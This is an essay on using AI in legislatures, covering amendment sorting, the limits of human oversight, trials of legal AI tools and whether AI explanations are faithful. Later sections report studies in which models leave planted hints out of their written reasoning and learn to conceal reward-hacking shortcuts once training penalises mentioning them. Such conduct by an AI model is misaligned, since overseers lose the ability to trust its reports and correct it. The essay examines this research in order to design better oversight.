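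Even before AI, members could avoid discussion with their colleagues, for example by submitting a text written by a lobbyist. AI makes this easier and available to everyone. It could also take over routine work and give members more time for debate. Metsola's argument is therefore persuasive against using AI to replace discussion, but much less persuasive against using it to prepare for discussion.

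On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members said that AI could support EU lawmaking, including by helping to evaluate and simplify legislation. They also said it should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports. The resolution is not binding, according to Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026).

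The statement about political responsibility was a late addition. The European Parliament's *θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στο πλαίσιο της ευρωπαϊκής ολοκλήρωσης* (2026), a draft dated 25 March by Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, the member in charge of the text, did not mention replacing political responsibility. It did already call for "human-centred" AI in the EU's institutions and treat AI as a constitutional matter because it affects the exercise of public power. The vote is only a rough guide to how many members share Zamboni's view, since the same resolution also called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and for new fundamental rights. The word "purely" also narrows the statement considerably, because very few uses of AI in a parliament are purely automated.

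### Sorting 2,000 amendments

Suppose members table 2,000 amendments to the deposit bill and the clerks use software to sort them into ten groups. One common method turns each amendment into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The program picks ten starting points, assigns every amendment to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Somebody has to choose the number of groups, because the amendments themselves don't determine it.

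In Zamboni's terms, this is organising knowledge, which AI may do. Stanciuc reports that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, took a similar position at Metsola's event. He said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain members' job, but that AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments.

Suppose the committee gives each group one hour. In a group of 600 amendments, each gets six seconds, while in a group of 40 each gets a minute and a half. Suppose 60 amendments would exempt small landlords. The program puts some with the definitions because they refer to people who own a single flat, and others with the tax amendments because they set a limit on rental income. The exemption therefore never gets its own hour, although grouping the amendments by who benefits would have made it one of the ten main issues. The program has influenced what members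 discuss, even though it has changed no text and can show exactly how it sorted the amendments.

Bresciani and Palmirani would probably classify this tool as assistive. They call AI "decision-making" only if a legal rule authorises it to take binding decisions without human intervention, whatever its practical effects. They know that people tend to accept what machines suggest, but reply that digital education can correct this tendency, and that without a formal test even a program that finds typing errors would count as a decision-maker. This reply works for typing errors but is weaker for the 60 amendments, because digital education does not make it easy to notice a group that does not exist. Bresciani and Palmirani themselves treat the order of legislative business as a political matter for which voters should be able to hold members or party groups responsible.

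The best defence of Zamboni's distinction is that clerks have long grouped amendments without taking over the legislature's judgement. Their list is a proposal, and the chair or committee exercises judgement in adopting it. A parliament can treat the software's list the same way. When a tool shapes the agenda, the public debate that Bresciani (2025) requires must happen before the committee adopts the groups, because afterwards members will be discussing whatever the groups contain.

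The chair could publish the proposed groups and their criteria, and let any member ask to move an amendment to another group or create a new one. If 150 members tabled the 2,000 amendments, each would have about 13 to check, and a strong interest in doing so. They would find most misplaced amendments but might not notice the missing group, because its 60 amendments come from many members and none of them sees the whole pattern. The clerks could run the program again with 15 groups, or sort the amendments by who would benefit, and show the committee the different versions. Someone would still need time to compare the versions, and a small opposition party may have nobody to spare.

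## Two objections: the demands ask too much, or achieve too little

A small party with no spare staff has two reasons to doubt the demands for transparency, explainability and human oversight. Strict demands might deny it a tool it badly needs. They might also give it a right to check the tool's output when it has no time to do so. The first concern leads to the more general objection that the demands are excessive, and the second to the objection that they protect nobody.

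### Judging the text and not its author

One objection is that parliament should ask only whether a text is correct and whether someone answers for it. If a clause in the deposit bill cites the right Act, follows the instructions and has a minister who will defend it, a member seems to gain little by also learning how a language model chose the words.

Bresciani and Palmirani point out that human experts are opaque too. So are the people who write for members every day, including researchers, lobbyists and legislative counsel (the chamber's own drafting lawyers). The lobbying industry already subsidises the writing of "baroque" American laws, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. Members do not always understand the finished text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) notes that around the Second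 World War, American tax bills became strings of small amendments that only a specialist could read in context. The expert drafters also wrote committee reports, which members used to make decisions about the text. If that was good lawmaking, a clear report on what a bill does may matter more than an account of how its author chose the wording.

Correctness is a more complicated standard than it sounds. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges. But it was about as formalist as a group of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to judge, so the paper left open whether the model was the better judge. In a bill, correctness works as a standard for questions such as whether an Act is still in force, but not for whether members should set the cap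 at two months' rent or three.

Even someone who cares only about correctness has reason to ask where a text came from, because people and AI models make different mistakes. A model may invent an Act. A human drafter seldom does, but may forget to update a cross-reference when working late. A reviewer with only ten minutes can use them better if they know which of the two wrote the clause. This is a reason to label AI-assisted texts, but not to require a full explanation of the model.

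### Where the comparison with human assistants fails

Members can allow for the loyalties of the people who assist them. A researcher usually wants the member to succeed, counsel has a professional duty to serve all sides, and a landlords' lobbyist works for landlords, so members can use the lobbyist's draft with that bias in mind. They have no similar guide for a language model, which may favour one side on housing for reasons that nobody in parliament knows.

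Dismissal also works differently for a chatbot than for a researcher. A researcher who invents a statute may lose their job, which gives other researchers a reason to be careful. A member can stop using a chatbot, but that threat does not make the chatbot more careful. The threat might influence the supplier, although a single office has little leverage over a large technology company.

Members can question a human assistant about a draft. If the assistant left holding fees out of the deposit cap, a member can ask why and learn that the ministry requested it by phone. A model can answer the same question fluently, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the draft. People also misremember or tidy up their reasons, but the assistant can name the official who called, and the member can then ask that official.

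Shared errors are the most serious difference, and members are unlikely to notice them from inside one office. Suppose ten researchers in different offices read the deposit bill, and each has a one in five chance of missing a loophole. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same AI summary, which misses such loopholes one time in twenty. The summary misses them a quarter as often as each researcher does, but the chance that every office misses the loophole rises to one in twenty.

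Real researchers read the same newspapers and briefings, so their mistakes are never fully independent, and staff who ask a model different questions will get different answers. Sharing a tool still clearly makes their mistakes more alike, and shared tools are already in use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the US House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. A rule that every important text needs at least one reader who has not used the shared tool would address this problem better than an explanation, since all ten offices would receive the same explanation.

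The objection also demands that someone answer for the text, which requires more openness than its supporters may expect. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of US federal agencies, Caputo (2026) argues that people cannot meaningfully review, contest or sanction an action that they cannot understand or attribute to anyone. Caputo calls an action scrutable if people can do both. This includes knowing which official or institution is responsible, and the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision. A minister could supply all of this for the deposit cap without knowing how the drafting software works. Caputo's argument therefore supports demands for justification and a named person more than it supports demands for technical explainability.

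### What understaffed legislatures could gain

Supporters of AI also point to the drawbacks of going without it. In testimony to the US Congress, Noveck (2025) said that committee staff are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that the expertise in Congress's three support agencies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Noveck also argues that *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, moved responsibility for some of the most complex areas of the economy from agency specialists to already overstretched congressional offices. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) traces part of the gap between workload and capacity to outdated tools and skills within legislatures.

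The Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the running of the US House, wrote that AI could "equalize" the capabilities of a lean Congress with those of the vast agencies it supervises. Caputo points out that when the US environmental regulator revised one number in its limit on fine particles in the air, the process took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. No committee could read all of that, but staff with a suitable tool could find the assumptions behind the number and question officials about them. Schneier on Security's article argues that AI might also help members write more detailed laws, which would leave the executive less discretion.

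Lobbyists can buy the same tools. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, contrasts lobbyists who digest the huge annual defence bill in a few clicks with legislative staff who still read and search it by hand. It suggests that AI could widen this gap or help to close it. If parliament demands explanations that no supplier can give, members will do without AI while ministries and lobbyists keep using it, and the demand will weaken the institution it was meant to protect.

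The tool still has to be good enough. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members, tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. The vast majority fell short of its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to the news site FedScoop. Models improved quickly in that period, so the result may not apply to the best current ones. The service's parent body, the Library of Congress, still asked for an extra $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

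The capacity argument is most convincing when members use AI to question the government. An error in a question to a minister is embarrassing, but the minister can correct it, whereas an error in a clause may become law.

### What trials of AI-assisted legal work found

Randomised trials give some idea of how much AI can add. In the first, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students realistic tasks to do with or without the language model GPT-4. The model made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

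*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval-augmented generation. When the study first appeared in 2025, it covered 127 students from two American law schools (LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). The six tasks included writing a legal memo, analysing a complaint, and drafting a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

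o1-preview improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks by roughly 10% to 28%, and Vincent did so by 8% to 15%. Both tools also reduced the time spent on five tasks by 12% to 37%. The published version of the study gives productivity gains of 50% to 130% on those five tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 pieces of invented content and work done with Vincent contained 3. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent did not lead to more invented content than working without AI. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access.

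For lawmaking, the details are less encouraging than the totals. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document in front of them. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, which is the task most like drafting a bill because both set rules for future conduct rather than argue about past events. Someone who judges texts by their correctness should therefore be cautious about these results, especially as better prose can make mistakes harder to spot. However, both tools date from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

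A follow-up trial in 2026 examined how students perform after they stop using AI. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, recruited about 100 upper-level law students. Students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those who worked alone, and finished sooner. Everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers suggest that AI had given them a stronger foundation, but these students may only have understood the materials better, without improving their reasoning in general.

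Finally, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. A parliament's drafting lawyers presumably resemble the students who wrote strong drafts, so they may gain more from AI that gathers the relevant law than from AI that rewrites their clauses. An inexperienced researcher in a small party could benefit from both.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

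Other critics think the demands make people feel safe without protecting them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world on tools such as the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whether to detain a defendant. Green found three approaches to oversight and argues that none works.

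Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions. Almost any human involvement is enough to escape such a rule, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes cases. Other policies rely on human discretion, but people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. A third group calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Under these policies, overseers are usually supposed to understand the system, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

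Green attributes failures of oversight more to the task than to the people doing it. Governments typically adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Training helps somewhat but does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

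Green also argues that oversight rules legitimize bad tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It still let judges consult the scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If scores may not change any sentence, courts have no reason to use them, and if they do change sentences, the court's doubts about them remain.

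A parliament can create the same circular problem when it attaches a warning to AI summaries telling members to read every amendment themselves. The summaries then save time only for members who ignore the warning, and it gives those members no protection. The parliament can avoid this by specifying the amendments for which members can safely rely on the summary, but it needs evidence about the tool to do so.

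Recent court rules show how easily institutions ask for review without having such evidence. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule that requires people who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated material. Williams argues that nobody can know how much review is enough without evidence of how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely a reader is to notice. A reader can check a citation in the text but would have to redo the research to find a precedent that the tool left out, because nothing in the text points to it. An AI summary that omits the exemption for furnished flats creates the same problem, because it looks complete.

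### The nearest human takes the blame

Ineffective oversight can also do harm by giving an institution somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the nearest operator in this way protects the technology's reputation.

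Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and drained cooling water from the reactor. Operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored problems with the plant's filters. Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, since they did make the accident worse, but she argues that attention stopped with them and did not reach the people who had designed and managed the system.

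Certification standards can place responsibility for a failure on the human from the start. Under US standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Pilots who mostly watch a computer fly lose practice, which may have contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot counts as having failed.

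The human operator does not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public only after investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before the facts are known.

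A scandal over a false citation in a bill would fit that description. Suppose a junior researcher has twenty minutes to check forty AI summaries and misses the one that cites a repealed Act. The chamber's administration chose the software and a party manager set the deadline, but the researcher's name is on the file. Unclear rules make this worse, and a congressional aide quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article was unsure what the rules on AI allow.

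Elected members are in a stronger position than a night-shift operator. They can reject a tool, demand more time or cut the tool's funding, so it is usually fair to hold them responsible for relying on it. The idea of the moral crumple zone applies better to their staff. It is also a reason to doubt that a correct text and a person who answers for it are enough, because a chamber could always name someone, even a person who had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

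### A task on which human checking worked

Green's evidence predates current language models, and much of it concerns predictions about individuals, which nobody can check at the time. Some legal tasks are easier to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

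The researchers built an assistant that assesses each requirement and highlights the passage in the court file that supports its answer. They had 66 law students review twelve cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

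This answers Green only in part, because the evidence that the assistant helped people is clearer than the evidence that people improved on the assistant. When students had to establish the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still in time, they were right 78% of the time without the assistant and 88% with it, but the assistant alone was right 87% of the time. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

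The design of the task may matter as much as the model. Reviewers had a fixed list of requirements, so a missing document showed up as an unmet requirement. This partly solves Williams's problem with omissions. Clerks could similarly require every amendment summary to state who is exempt, when the change takes effect and which Acts it alters, with a link to the text for each answer. If the entry for exemptions was "none", a member could check it in seconds. A checklist works less well for consequences that nobody thought to include.

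### Making institutions justify the tool

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the person who uses a tool to the institution that adopts it. For high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the tool in writing and obtain democratic approval before using it. He does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them run without human oversight.

The agency must first show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and Green mentions facial recognition by the police as a candidate. Other uses depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. Green judges trustworthiness by rigorous tests and by openness about the tool's code and training data. A trustworthy tool can largely take over a decision that requires little discretion. If a decision requires much discretion and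 the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

If people are to work with the tool, the agency must then show that they can do so effectively, and the default assumption is that oversight does not work until the agency proves that it does. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, then experiments with the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body then reviews the agency's report and can reject the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without city council approval.

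For the amendment summaries, the clerks might give the tool to half of a group of staff and only the amendments to the other half, then test what both groups know about the bill. They would publish the results, including how often people noticed planted errors, and a committee would vote on whether to adopt the tool. If a bad summary later misled the chamber, members could ask why the committee had approved a tool that failed the test, or why nobody had tested it. They would then be questioning people who had a real choice, as well as the researcher with forty summaries.

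The proposal fits parliaments less well than government agencies. Green relies on an elected body to check the agency, but a parliament that buys software for itself would be checking its own purchase. A majority could approve a tool that happens to favor it. Requiring the consent of opposition groups, or letting them commission their own tests, would reduce this risk.

Tests also take time and money, which understaffed legislatures lack, and the results can become outdated when the supplier updates the model. Caputo proposes a legal rule that would require a new procedure after any sufficiently important change to an agency's AI system, and a parliament could write a similar condition into its contracts. Williams wants computer scientists to build shared benchmarks and test kits that institutions can run on their own private documents. Small parliaments could then share much of the cost,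 but each would still have to check that the results hold for its own language and style of amendment.

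## Whether an AI system can explain its output

Tests on old amendments might show a parliament that a tool is right 95% of the time, but a drafter cannot use them to determine whether a particular answer is wrong. For that, the drafter needs an explanation of that answer. Software can offer several kinds of explanation, and they prove very different things.

### Five explanations of one answer

Suppose clause 3 of the deposit bill bars all landlords from demanding more than two months' rent, while section 12 of an older tenancy Act lets landlords of furnished flats demand three. A drafter asks an AI system whether clause 3 is consistent with existing law, and the system answers that the clause conflicts with section 12.

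The system could support this answer with a link to the source passage. If the link leads to the official text, the drafter can confirm that section 12 exists and read it to see the conflict. The link does not prove that section 12 will still be in force when the bill takes effect, or that no other provision already resolves the conflict. A link is also much weaker evidence for consistency than for a conflict, because consistency is a claim about the whole statute book, which no single passage can establish. If the system had answered "consistent" and linked to three sections, the drafter could confirm only that the bill does not conflict with those three.

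Another approach gives each word of the input a score for how much it mattered. A simple version deletes one word at a time and measures how the probability of the answer changes:

score of a word = P(answer, given the full text) − P(answer, given the text without that word)

If the model gives "conflict" a probability of 0.90, and only 0.55 after the software deletes "furnished" from section 12, the word scores 0.35. This is evidence about causes, because the software changed the text and measured the effect. But the method can miss words the answer depends on. If "furnished" appears twice and either occurrence is enough to produce the answer, deleting one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero. A high score also doesn't show why the word mattered. The model may have compared the two limits, or it may have learned that questions about furnished flats usually have the answer "conflict".

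Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The steps here might be that clause 3 covers all landlords, that section 12 sets a higher limit for some of them, and that both limits cannot apply to the same flat. The drafter can check each step, and a mistake in one is a good reason to distrust the answer. If every step is correct, the drafter has a sound argument for the answer but does not know whether the model reached it that way.

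A derivation from explicit rules removes this doubt. Let R be the monthly rent and D the deposit. Clause 3 allows a deposit only if D ≤ 2R, and section 12 allows one for a furnished flat if D ≤ 3R. A program that searches for deposits allowed by one provision and forbidden by the other will find every D above 2R and up to 3R, which at a rent of 900 is any deposit above 1,800 and up to 2,700. The explanation lists the steps the program took, so it is faithful by construction. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a program before solving it, but notes that this does not extend to open-ended questions that resist such translation. Even where the method works, the guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. If the program's definition of a deposit wrongly omits holding fees, the explanation will still match the program's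 steps, but the answer may be wrong.

Finally, the system could give a legal justification. In many legal systems a later law overrides an earlier one, but courts also presume that a general law leaves an older, more specific exception in place. Clause 3 might therefore abolish the higher limit for furnished flats or leave it standing, and the bill should settle this by amending section 12. This is probably the most useful explanation for the drafter, who now knows what to fix. It shows that the answer is legally defensible, but not that the system relied on these reasons or that there is no better argument on the other side.

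The IPU accepts that different people need different explanations, and asks parliaments to write documentation for decision-makers and those responsible for AI governance, in addition to what the development team produces. It also states that explainability declines as systems become more complex. This is true of their inner workings, but complex models now write far more about their reasoning than simple ones did, so they can look easier to explain. Whether they are easier to explain depends on how accurately that text describes the process that produced the output.

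### How researchers test written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must make a difference to the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must include every important cause, though it need not report every internal calculation. It must also be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. This last condition is odd, because a model could reason badly and report this accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the point but keep the condition.

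Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly from its billions of internal numbers, so they often change the input and observe the effect on the output. In one common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then calculate the faithfulness rate, which is the share of switched answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint.

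With a drafting tool, the hint could be a line in the request saying that the minister's office believes clause 3 is consistent with existing law. If this line changes the tool's answer from "conflict" to "consistent", but the tool's reasoning discusses only the wording of section 12, the reasoning the drafter reads omits what changed the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied this test with six types of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a drafter cannot assume that a detailed explanation discloses what influenced the answer.

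Young's own study, from March 2026, tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same types of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, which suggests that low faithfulness is not a fixed property of such systems. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Comparisons between studies need care, because the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways.

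The type of hint mattered too. Across all models, the reasoning mentioned only 53.9% of the hints that played on the models' tendency to agree with the user, the type most like the line about the minister's office. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A parliament that tested its tool only with obviously improper instructions could therefore get a reassuring result that did not apply to ordinary requests.

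Users may also see less than the researchers did. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way, the drafter does not see the hint mentioned. Outsiders usually cannot see the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models, and *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out only the crucial steps and resolves elementary ones internally. This makes the newest systems harder to test than the open ones.

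Tests with planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that they can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might lead a model to a good argument that it then really uses. The model's stated reasoning would then omit the hint but correctly include the argument. However, researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models gave the same answer to contradictory questions and constructed a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where the reasoning contained nothing false but left out important parts of the decision.

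Drafters can test a system by asking it contradictory questions in separate sessions. For example, they could ask in one session whether clause 3 is compatible with section 12, and in another whether the two conflict. If the system answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers may also both be wrong.

Researchers often skip such checks too. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, and found that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model works. In law and finance the figure was three of 13 papers, too small a sample to say much about the field. The overall finding is still a reason to ask any supplier who advertises a tool that "shows its reasoning" how they tested that claim.

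### What happened when training put pressure on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers reward models for successful answers, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests when it does not work. If developers penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still using it.

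Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's newest models, analyses an existing training run to estimate the effect of training a model's written reasoning directly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that did not train the reasoning directly, which suggests that this training caused the decline.

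Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement while the problem was getting worse. But at the end of the run the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would have caught many of them. The result was more extreme in Anthropic's 2025 study, where models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

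Google's figures come from one model under one kind of pressure. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the result does not imply that Gemini 4 Argon hides its reasons. It also does not show that legal drafting tools take shortcuts or that a third of their mistakes go unmentioned.

The supplier of a drafting tool could create similar pressure with good intentions. Suppose lawyers rate the tool's explanations, and the supplier trains it to produce the ones they like. Lawyers will probably prefer orderly reasoning that cites recognised authorities to a statement that the answer follows the view of the minister's office. The tool may then learn to omit such statements while still following the office's view. A parliament should ask suppliers whether they rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning during training, and not treat a drop in visible problems as proof of fewer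 problems.

### Whether the cited law exists, supports the answer and matters to it

A drafter can look up the citations in an AI system's answer without knowing anything about the model. However, a cited Act may exist but not support the statement that cites it, and even an Act that supports the answer may not have influenced it.

The best-known early test of commercial legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues. It put over 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that used retrieval-augmented generation, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Each tool hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of its answers. The products and the models behind them have changed since, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The definition is still useful because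 it covers real cases that the tools misrepresented, which a count of invented cases would miss.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) examined whether AI models' answers depend on the law they cite. They tested seven open-weight models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the holdings of American precedents, and confidentiality agreements. For most tasks, they kept the facts the same and replaced the legal authority in the question with an unrelated one. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model that applies the law should find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

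When instructed to name the governing authority, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. In most of the tasks the question supplied the authority, so this result is not evidence of skill at legal research. The models' verdicts depended on the authority much less reliably. After the swap, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the European and Supreme Court cases and in 43.3% to 50.0% of the contract cases. A model built for legal reasoning did no better on this measure than the general ones.

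An unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, since the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the correct answer had to change, and report that the gap remained. They also checked whether verdicts changed only because the wording did. In one set of European cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% after the swap. Some of the changes that appeared to reflect the law were therefore probably due to phrasing.

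Their results on American precedents are less convincing. They replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text as it was. At most 21.7% of answers changed, but a good lawyer might also have chosen the same holding from the remaining text. The samples were small, usually 30 cases per comparison, and the models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The method may be more useful to parliaments than the percentages. A drafter could replace section 12 with an unrelated provision on noise and ask the tool again. If it still reported a conflict, its answer would not have depended on what section 12 said, even though it cited that section.

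A tool can also depart from a source that it cites correctly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave older models documents to follow, including "opposing" ones, and classified the reasoning behind their output. In 65.1% of its reasoning on opposing sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. For a parliament, the risk is greatest when the source is controversial. A member who asks for a summary of a bill on vaccination needs to know what the bill contains, even if its premises are wrong. Comparing the summary with the bill would reveal either kind of departure, but reading the model's reasoning would reveal only departures that the model mentions there.

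### Whether checkable reasons are enough

One could reply that lawmakers should stop asking why a model produced its answer, because they need reasons they can check and the true causes are a matter for engineers. Law already treats people this way. An appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment and does not investigate whether the judge really decided on a hunch. Mobilio and colleagues' example of a model that assesses regional powers rests on the same idea.

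The reply seems right for a question such as the one about clause 3. The drafter can read both provisions, see the conflict and amend section 12, whether the model compared the limits or recognised a familiar pattern. Barez and colleagues give an arithmetic example of such a shortcut. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, although it described the ordinary method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues consider explanations of this kind useful if someone validates them. They are much more critical of reasoning that conceals the effect of a hint, which they consider actively misleading.

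Checkable reasons are less helpful when the system finds that a clause is consistent with existing law, because the reasons may all be correct and still omit a conflicting section in another Act. The drafter then needs to know which laws the system searched and on what date. An ordinary search log can supply this information about how the answer was produced, and nobody has to understand the model.

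The problem is harder when the law supports both answers. Whether clause 3 abolishes the higher limit for furnished flats is open to argument, and a capable model can write a respectable justification for either view. If the line about the minister's office determines which one the drafter receives, every reason given may still be valid, so checking the reasons will not reveal the influence. The IPU advises parliaments to make clear when output is probabilistic rather than factual. That would warn the drafter that another answer was possible, but would not show why the system gave this one. Asking the system for the best argument on each side would help more, because the drafter would then have to choose.

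Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in AI capability must not reduce the ability to scrutinise AI systems. For lawmaking, this is more persuasive as a demand on the institution than on each member or drafter. An individual can usually work with sources and legal reasons, but the parliament that buys the tool has to find out what influences its answers. It can do so by experiment, without a complete account of the model. Its staff could submit 50 contestable clauses twice, once with a line about the government's preferred answer and once without. If 15 answers changed to match the government's view, the opposition would have good reason to object to the tool, even if all 15 justifications were legally sound.

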